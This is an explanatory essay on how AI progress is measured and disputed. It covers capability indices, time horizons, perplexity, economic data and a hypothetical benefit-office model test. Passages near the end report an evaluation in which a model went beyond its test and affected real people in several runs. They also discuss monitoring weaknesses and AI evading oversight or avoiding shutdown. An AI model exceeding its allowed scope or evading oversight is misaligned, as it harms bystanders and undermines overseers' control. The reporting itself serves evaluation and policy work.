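Some people have moved the other way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that AI is dangerous, once predicted that it would soon make radiologists obsolete. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Bolt (2026) reports that Hinton has admitted the error. The admission worked against Hinton, since Bolt, who writes for the conservative site Townhall, used it to argue against AI "doomerism". But a wrong forecast about radiologists' jobs is weak evidence of how much the models have improved or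 how dangerous they are.

The payments company Klarna promoted its AI chatbot as doing the work of hundreds of customer service agents. According to Qi and Wang, it later moved to bring back human workers, saying that AI's speed had to be combined with human empathy. Klarna had a commercial reason to defend its original claim, so its reversal is better evidence than a critic's complaint. But this evidence is about customer service at one company, not AI progress in general.

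In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes going from excitement about AI to extreme concern. Borretti used to assume that people would still find work after machines became generally intelligent, and now doubts that the state would look after people who had no economic or political power. Someone could change their mind in this way without changing their view of how much AI models have improved.

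### What an accusation of bias can settle

There is little direct evidence that motives drive people's judgments of AI progress. The experiments on motivated reasoning were about the death penalty, gun control and other political issues. Kahan and colleagues expected such reasoning only on the few factual questions where a belief has become a symbol of group membership.

Beliefs about AI cluster in groups. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that many people who expect superintelligence soon work on AI or belong to the rationalist and effective altruist communities, two overlapping movements with a long-standing interest in the subject. Loyalty could explain this clustering, but so could shared information. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss these people as charlatans, partly because they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting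 records. Williams also separates the direction of their claims from the speed and scale, so a reader can accept the direction and still question the rest.

The effect of people's interests is hard to isolate because people with different interests also tend to have different experience of AI. AI company staff profit from progress, but they also use models that nobody else can try. Workers who fear for their jobs may do the kinds of work on which AI has improved least. METR's staff reported unusually small gains from AI, even though their work matters more if AI is powerful. For a better test, researchers could copy Kahan's design by showing an AI company's shareholders and its critics the same table of results for an old and a new model, swapping the headings at random, and counting each group's mistakes.

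Proof that the maker is biased would not show whether the model is better. Suppose Sam convinces Ruth that the maker would have announced a leap 95% of the time whatever the model was like. The announcement is then not evidence either way, so she should return to 50%, but go no lower. To persuade her that the model is no better, Sam would need evidence about the model itself.

Motives matter even less when outsiders can check the evidence, as they can with PSI's proof, and most when only the company can.

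In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused Todd of repeating the hype of AI company leaders. The article's forecasts for the end of 2026 turned out to be too low, so readers who lowered them because they suspected hype would have been even less accurate.

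## Whether one number can track progress

People must agree on what to measure before they can grade a forecast of AI progress. Researchers and companies have proposed several measures, including how well a model predicts text, the length of task it can finish, and an index that combines many benchmarks. Economists can also look for AI's effects on productivity and revenue. These measures can give very different impressions of the same models.

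### Combining many tests into one index

A single benchmark shows progress only while models score above chance and below its ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored less than four points higher two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Someone who watched only MMLU would think that progress had almost stopped after GPT-4.

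Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. They put both on one scale and assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ( *α*_b × ( *C*_m − *D*_b ) )

Here *C*_m is the capability of model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α*_b is the slope, or how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps every score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

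Suppose the slope is 1. On a benchmark whose difficulty matches the model's capability, a two-unit gain in capability raises the score from 50% to 88%. On an easier benchmark, where the model already scores 95%, the same gain raises the score only to 99%.

The equation can also be used to compare models that took different tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old test and 12% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The new test must be two units harder. If a later model takes only the new test and scores 50%, it is two units more capable than the old model, and its expected score on the old test is 88%.

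Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 came out at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a gain of half a unit is enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 88%, so a score can rise sharply within a year while the index rises at its usual pace.

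Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which has a different scale. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI also found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At the faster pace, Gemini 3 Pro's margin of error spans more than five months of progress, so the index is much better at comparing generations of models than at ranking two close rivals.

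These results support the view that progress sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI compared four measures and found an acceleration in three, but cautioned that it might not extend beyond fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

No single number can describe everything a model does, as Ho and colleagues accept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers reply that their simple equation still works well, explaining on average about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. This fit is a good reason to use the index to track long-run trends, but not to choose a model for analysing images.

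An index also has the faults of the benchmark scores it combines, including contamination. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues used came from outside sources with different harnesses. An index can also lack scores for new models. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had not released an official score for it, so other people had to estimate one.

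Two indices with similar names may not be comparable either. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, too little data connects the internal tests with the public ones to compare the two sets of scores directly. For example, the score of 149 that OpenAI's o3 gets on Anthropic's version does not show that o3 was five points behind Gemini 3 Pro.

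Somebody also has to decide which tests go into an index. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had reached version 5 of its index by October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, summed up the difficulty as "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing, or raising a score step by step, is expensive, but AI companies know how to do it. Nobody has an equally clear method for building a meaningful test of the best models. New tests may suit current models better, but people who compare scores from version 5 and earlier versions may mistake a change in the tests for a change in the models.

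### How long a task a model can finish

An index score of 2.65 means little to anyone who doesn't already know the scale. METR's time horizon expresses capability in hours of human work instead. METR gives people a large set of tasks and records how long they take, then has each model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve on which the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. A curve of this kind can be written as:

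odds of success = ( *h* / *t* )^*β*

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours and *β* is 1. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches on tasks that take a person ten hours. A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which it reaches on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes. One manager could hear that AI "can do a week's work" and another that it is dependable for less than half an hour, and both claims could come from the same curve.

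The 80% figure in this example is realistic, since Margondai and colleagues also put the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon. The 99% figure is only an illustration, because researchers disagree about the shape of the curve at very high success rates.

In 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 each year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year.

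Ho and colleagues found that their index predicted METR's horizons fairly well, with this conversion:

time horizon in minutes = exp( 3.69 × *C*_m − 4.58 )

METR estimates a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. If capability kept rising from GPT-5's level at the rate researchers estimated in 2025, the best model of September 2026 would have a horizon between 18 and 44 hours. The latest horizon, a work week, is within that range, so it is evidence of very fast progress but does not by itself show that progress is faster than it was in 2025. The comparison is rough because METR has since added much longer tasks.

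A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If successive models took equally long to make each increase, their underlying ability must have improved faster during the second.

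A bigger limitation is that METR's tasks come mainly from software and research engineering. Its November 2026 update added some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

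Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon badly overstates what AI does in real workplaces. OpenAI and Google published figures on the tasks AI completes inside their own companies. Naam compared these with estimates that convert index scores into METR horizons, all at 80% success. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

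Naam's comparison gives strong reason not to read "a work week" as a description of office life. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because its long horizons are extrapolations. Real work involves unclear instructions, missing files and colleagues who change their minds, while a test needs a task that many models can attempt under the same conditions. A model's horizon could rise quickly on test tasks and slowly in an office, and both figures would be accurate for their settings.

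### How well a model predicts text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Later training, including reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a text and combines the results:

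perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p* )

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each correct token and *N* is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A model that gives one correct token a probability of a half and the next an eighth also has a perplexity of 4 over those two tokens. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

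OpenAI uses the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, which is 1.39 for a perplexity of 4. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. This means the typical probability assigned to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company's models began to show transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once their loss fell below 0.8, although the numerical changes look small.

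In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Predicting the next line of a computer program, for example, is easier for a model that has worked out what the program does. Perplexity is also practical because it needs no answer key or human judge, and it can keep improving while a model is far from perfect prediction, whereas many benchmarks saturate within months.

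OpenAI published log-perplexity values for 13 models, tested on a fixed set of code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

This strongly supports the view that something changed at OpenAI in 2026, but it does not mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity values. Toby Ord also worries that OpenAI's measurement method produced the sudden change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

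The same chart would have misled people in earlier years. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years. Reasoning models arrived in that time, and their gains came from later training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some examples, with capability scores from Anthropic's index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
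| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher on capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models but scored 12 points below o3 on capability. Ranking the models only by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, would therefore put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3.

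Comparing different companies' models is even harder, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a short passage equally well, each giving it a total probability of 1 in 4,096. The first divides the passage into six tokens and has a perplexity of 4, since 4⁶ is 4,096. The second divides it into four longer tokens and has a perplexity of 8, since 8⁴ is also 4,096. Testers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they also need to test the models on the same text, and each company has so far used its own.

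### A proposal to limit AI by its perplexity

The choice of measure became a policy question in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

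Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say what that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own pretraining loss and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

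One problem with using loss to track progress is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Another problem is that companies could change the loss without changing much else, by adjusting the training or the format of the test. For instance, a company whose limit depended on how well its model predicted code could put less code into pretraining and teach programming later.

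The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warned that companies could use their time below a limit to find better ways to train models, and might then move much faster once allowed to pass it.

Part of this criticism applies only to perplexity used alone. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than the debate over a single number makes them seem. Before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan now proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would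 be harder to game, but regulators would have to decide what to do when one measure exceeded its limit and the others did not.

Loss is most useful for comparing models from the same company. If OpenAI tests its models on the same text in the same way, a fall in loss is good evidence that its pretraining got better. OpenAI's loss values can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. According to oaoage, only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, and even the slopes depend on what text each company chose.

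### Output, revenue and jobs

Economic results have an advantage over all these measures because they record whether anyone produced more. The most common is output per hour, which is the inflation-adjusted value of what an economy produces divided by the hours people worked. An AI company can train its model to do well on a benchmark but would find it much harder to fake a rise in a country's output.

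A model's effect on output per hour is heavily diluted across the workforce. Margondai and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey from late 2025 in which 21% of US workers said they did at least some of their work with AI. Suppose AI makes those workers 10% more productive, and they are otherwise typical of the workforce. Output per hour then rises by about 2.1%. If a much better model raises their gain from 10% to 12%, output per hour rises by only another 0.4%, and even that takes time to appear.

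Companies need months or years to buy new tools, train staff and reorganise their work. The hours they spend on this count immediately, while the benefits come later, so output per hour could fall at first. People also use free chatbots for things that never enter the national accounts, such as help with a child's homework, so a new release can make that help better without raising measured output.

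Many other causes can produce the same figures. In a recession, employers may lay off their least productive workers, which raises output per hour without any new technology. A fall in energy prices or a boom in factory building can also change output per hour. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would need to know what would have happened without AI and separate the effects of the latest models from those of older ones that people were only now learning to use.

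Margondai and colleagues report that experiments show how people's work should change when they use AI, but that this change is so far barely visible in labour-market data. Sceptics can take this to mean that the gains are small in practice. Others can answer that the data describe jobs organised around older models. Both readings fit the evidence, so economic data are a poor way to judge whether this year's model is better than last year's. They become more informative with time. If companies used very capable models widely for many years and output per hour still did not grow faster, claims of large practical gains would be hard to defend.

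Revenue reacts sooner, since customers can subscribe the day a model launches. Todd looked at it for signs that AI progress was accelerating. The leading AI companies' revenue seemed to be growing faster, mostly because of Anthropic. But Todd warned that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, so its growth might slow to the pace of the whole field. A company can also earn more because it hired more salespeople, or less because it cut prices after making its models cheaper to run.

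Todd also considered the price of renting computing power. Better algorithms let a company do more valuable work with each chip, so the price should rise if algorithms improve rapidly while the supply of chips grows slowly. Todd thought it might be rising. However, a shortage of chips or a rush of new customers would also raise the price, so a rise alone is not enough to show that algorithms improved.

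### Matching the number to the dispute

People can avoid some arguments by choosing a measure that fits their question:

| Question in dispute | Most useful measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Have the best models improved over several years? | Capability index | Which abilities improved most |
| Can models now do longer technical tasks? | Time horizon | Whether they are reliable enough for unsupervised work |
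| Has one company's pretraining improved? | Perplexity on a fixed text | What later training added |
| Is AI making a country more productive? | Output per hour | Which models or other causes were responsible |

Users can't tell from any of these measures how much a new model will help them. This is because, in the equation behind the capability index, a person's own task is like a small private benchmark with its own difficulty and slope, and the index contains neither.

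Suppose a new model gains half a unit of capability over the old one. A surveyor uses it for long planning files, on which the old model succeeded half the time. A clerk uses it for short letters, on which the old model succeeded 98% of the time. If the success curve has a slope of 4 for both tasks, the surveyor's success rate rises to 88% and the clerk's to 99.7%, a change the clerk may never notice. The clerk's results could even get worse if the new model is weaker at letters than its overall score predicts, just as Claude models did worse on GeoBench than their overall scores predicted.

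The two could estimate the difficulties and slopes of their own tasks by running several generations of models on them. But doing so would already measure what they wanted to know, so they would no longer need the index.

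## How a policymaker could settle a dispute about progress

An office that wants to know whether a new model does its work better has to test the model on that work. Helen, an invented official, runs a housing-benefit office that decides 20,000 claims a year. An AI model reads each file and drafts a decision letter, which a caseworker checks and signs. The supplier now offers a newer model that costs twice as much per token. Two experts, Omar and Nina, both know the field well, but Omar tells Helen that the new model is much better at casework and Nina tells her that it isn't. Helen can't work out who is right by listening to more argument.

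### Writing the claim down

Helen first asks the two experts to agree on a testable prediction. They settle on this: "On housing-benefit claims, in the office's own case software, experienced caseworkers will prefer letters from the 3 November snapshot at medium effort to letters from the 12 March snapshot at high effort." The prediction specifies the versions, effort settings, harness and tasks, so neither expert can say afterwards that Helen tested the wrong thing.

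Some disputes end at this step. Omar might have been thinking of an agent that requests missing documents by itself, which Helen's software doesn't allow, while Nina was thinking only of letters.

Each expert then writes down a prediction and a result that would change their mind. Omar expects caseworkers to prefer the new model's letter 65% of the time when they have a preference, and will stop saying "much better" if the figure is below 55%. Nina expects 50%, and will accept that the new model is better if the margin of error excludes 50%. If an expert can't name a result that would change their mind, Helen has no reason to expect a test to change it.

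### Choosing the files and running both models

A computer picks 250 closed files at random, because Omar might choose long, complicated claims and Nina might choose simple ones. A clerk removes the names and the original decision letter, which would give away the answer. The files have never been online, so neither model is likely to have seen them in training.

If complex claims make up a tenth of the office's work, a random sample will include only about 25 of them, and the margin of error for those claims will be about 20 percentage points either way. If Omar's argument is about complex claims in particular, Helen needs a separate sample of them and should report that result separately.

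Both models get the same budget for each file. The agreed sentence specifies different effort settings because, at the supplier's prices, the old model at high effort costs about as much per letter as the new one at medium. The comparison at equal cost is the one that matters to a buyer, but it could understate what the new model can do, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained most when they could use very many tokens. Helen therefore runs a second, smaller comparison with both models at maximum effort.

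The office also wrote its instructions for the old model, and they may not suit the new one. Each expert gets a day and thirty practice files to improve the instructions for the model they favour. None of the practice files appears in the test.

### Grading without knowing which is which

The software puts both letters for each file into the same template and shows them side by side in random order. A caseworker picks the better one or calls a tie. The caseworker also marks whether each letter is fit to send and notes any serious error, because the better of two letters may still wrongly refuse someone's claim. Omar, Nina and the supplier don't grade anything.

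Caseworkers might recognise the new model from its style, so when they have finished, Helen asks them to guess which letters it wrote. If they do no better than chance, they couldn't tell which model wrote which letter. If they are usually right, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have recognised the style and favoured it, or simply assumed that the better letter came from the newer model.

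Helen gives each file to one caseworker and asks for a second opinion on forty of them to see how often people agree. Four caseworkers judging the same 50 files would produce 200 verdicts, but these would contain much less information than one verdict on each of 200 files, because an unusual file would count four times.

### How many comparisons are enough

Of the 250 comparisons, 50 are ties and 200 are decisive. The new model wins 120 of the decisive ones, which is 60%. The standard-error formula for benchmark scores also works for win rates, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result. The same win rate therefore means different things at different sample sizes:

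| Decisive comparisons | Wins for the new model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 74% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |
| 800 | 480 | 57% to 63% |

With 50 comparisons, the interval contains both Omar's 65% and Nina's 50%, so the test wouldn't settle the dispute. With 200, the interval excludes 50%, so by her own rule Nina has to accept that the new model is better. It may be only slightly better, since the true rate could be as low as 53%. Helen would need four times as many comparisons to halve the margin of error.

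She can also ask how well each prediction fits the result. A score of 120 out of 200 is about 19 times as likely if the true rate is 65% as if it is 50%. A score of 30 out of 50 is only about twice as likely.

Helen should do this arithmetic before the test. If the true win rate is 60%, a test with 200 decisive comparisons has about a four in five chance of excluding 50%, while a test with 50 has about a one in three chance. If the true rate is only 55%, she needs about 800 decisive comparisons for the same four in five chance. An office that can run only 50 should expect to detect only a very large difference.

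The number of ties also matters. Helen's caseworkers preferred the new letter in 48% of all files and the old one in 32%. If the same 120 wins and 80 losses had come from 1,000 files, they would have preferred the new letter in 12% of files and the old one in 8%. The win rate, which excludes ties, would still be 60%, but for most claims it would make no difference which model the office used.

Rare errors need a separate calculation. If caseworkers find no serious errors in the new model's 250 letters, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, in an office that decides 20,000 claims a year, about 240 people a year would get a letter with a serious error. The test can justify using the new model to draft letters, but not to send them unchecked.

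### Secret files, full records and a second round

Suppliers will want to do well on Helen's test once they know about it. She gives another 100 files to an independent body, such as a national audit office, which runs the same comparison and never releases the files. If a later model does much better on Helen's files than on the secret ones, the supplier may have tuned the model to her files. The body's contract with the supplier should forbid the supplier from keeping the requests.

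Helen then publishes every run, including crashes, refusals and files she had to drop, because even one missing answer can mislead. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as negative, and that the sample was too small to reveal much about risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate. It published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see what changed.

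Privacy law will probably stop Helen from publishing the files. She can still publish the instructions, the software version, and each claim's type and verdict, so another benefit office can repeat the test on its own files.

A year later she repeats it with a newer model and includes the March snapshot again as a fixed reference, because the caseworkers' standards may have risen, as Chen and colleagues found among Arena voters. In the first round, caseworkers marked 80% of the March snapshot's letters as fit to send. In the second, they approve 72% of its letters and 85% of the newest model's. Comparing the newest model's 85% with last year's 80% would suggest a gain of 5 points. The second round alone shows a gain of 13 points, which is a fairer measure because the same caseworkers graded both models' letters on the same files.

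### What official and outside testers may see

Governments and independent evaluators already test new models, but mostly to find out whether the models are dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access that ordinary customers don't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI ran Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on. AISI no longer does this as standard.

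AISI's own report of the incident gives the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Readers can therefore work out that the true rate in that setup was probably between about 11% and 35%, which they couldn't do if they knew only that there were nine incidents.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government early access to advanced models. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the government can get access up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners. A rejected draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is long enough for a test like Helen's, but outsiders can't judge how the government uses the time. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked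 the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that Congress needs it to write rules.

The terms of access affect what an outside reviewer can learn and publish, as METR's work with Anthropic shows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report, relied solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, so an outsider with only the public report could have been too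 confident in that monitoring.

Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the team has six researchers with company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

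Better access did not mean that the public saw more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know that evidence was removed but have to trust METR about what it contained.

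*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows what a private version can add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's later range of 1.3 to 3 shows that this kind of evidence is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

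This uncertainty affects decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and adds that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to reject its findings, since METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate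 more than once.

Writing personally rather than for METR, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque expert judgment. Companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Helen's experts had to agree on a sentence before she could test anything, and by Cotra's account the field has not yet agreed on one for its most important question.

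### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, will add another set of testers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements.

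The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from December, reports that the companies have agreed to each form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

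The accord also doesn't define who may be an auditor or what counts as independence. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it examines, or might accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods and state what they did not examine. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from strict standards, but Helen could put the same conditions in a contract with anyone who tests a model for her.

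The terms differ a lot from one tester to another:

| Tester | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models with some safeguards off | Its own reports, including numbers of runs |
| US government, June order | Models up to 30 days early, if the developer agrees | The review framework was not public in September |
| METR, October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Its review, subject to a veto that Anthropic didn't use |
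| METR team inside Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see | Its findings, apart from redactions |
| Auditors under the accord | The company's safety controls | Undefined, though a board committee gets their reports |

None of these testers would answer Helen's question, because a model can pass every safety audit and still write poor benefit letters. A government could answer such questions cheaply by having a body like AISI keep secret test files for many departments and run each new model on them.

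### What opponents have settled by working together

Omar and Nina designed their test together, and people with much larger disagreements have tried something similar. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and other *AI 2027* co-authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. Both sides agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon, but that AI might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. Both expected AI to be at least as important as the internet and thought nobody yet knew how to align it reliably. They also agreed that governments should be able to track what happens inside AI companies, and that companies should report more and accept audits.

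In their joint statement, the two sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became far more capable, and that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be normal. They still disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive, which no joint statement could resolve. For a policymaker, their agreement on audits and reporting may be more useful, because those measures don't have to wait until the dispute is resolved.

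The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more formal method in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. They asked both groups to find questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, neither group had moved far towards the other, and the median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

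One of the best questions the researchers found was whether an evaluator such as METR would report that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. Much of the dispute was about timing, because the groups were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance of that at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

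These forecasters were arguing about the rest of the century, while Omar and Nina were arguing about letters a caseworker can read in ten minutes. A test works well when the two sides disagree mostly about its result. If Nina's real objection is that AI will never replace caseworkers, she can accept Helen's 60% without changing her mind.

### Obstacles

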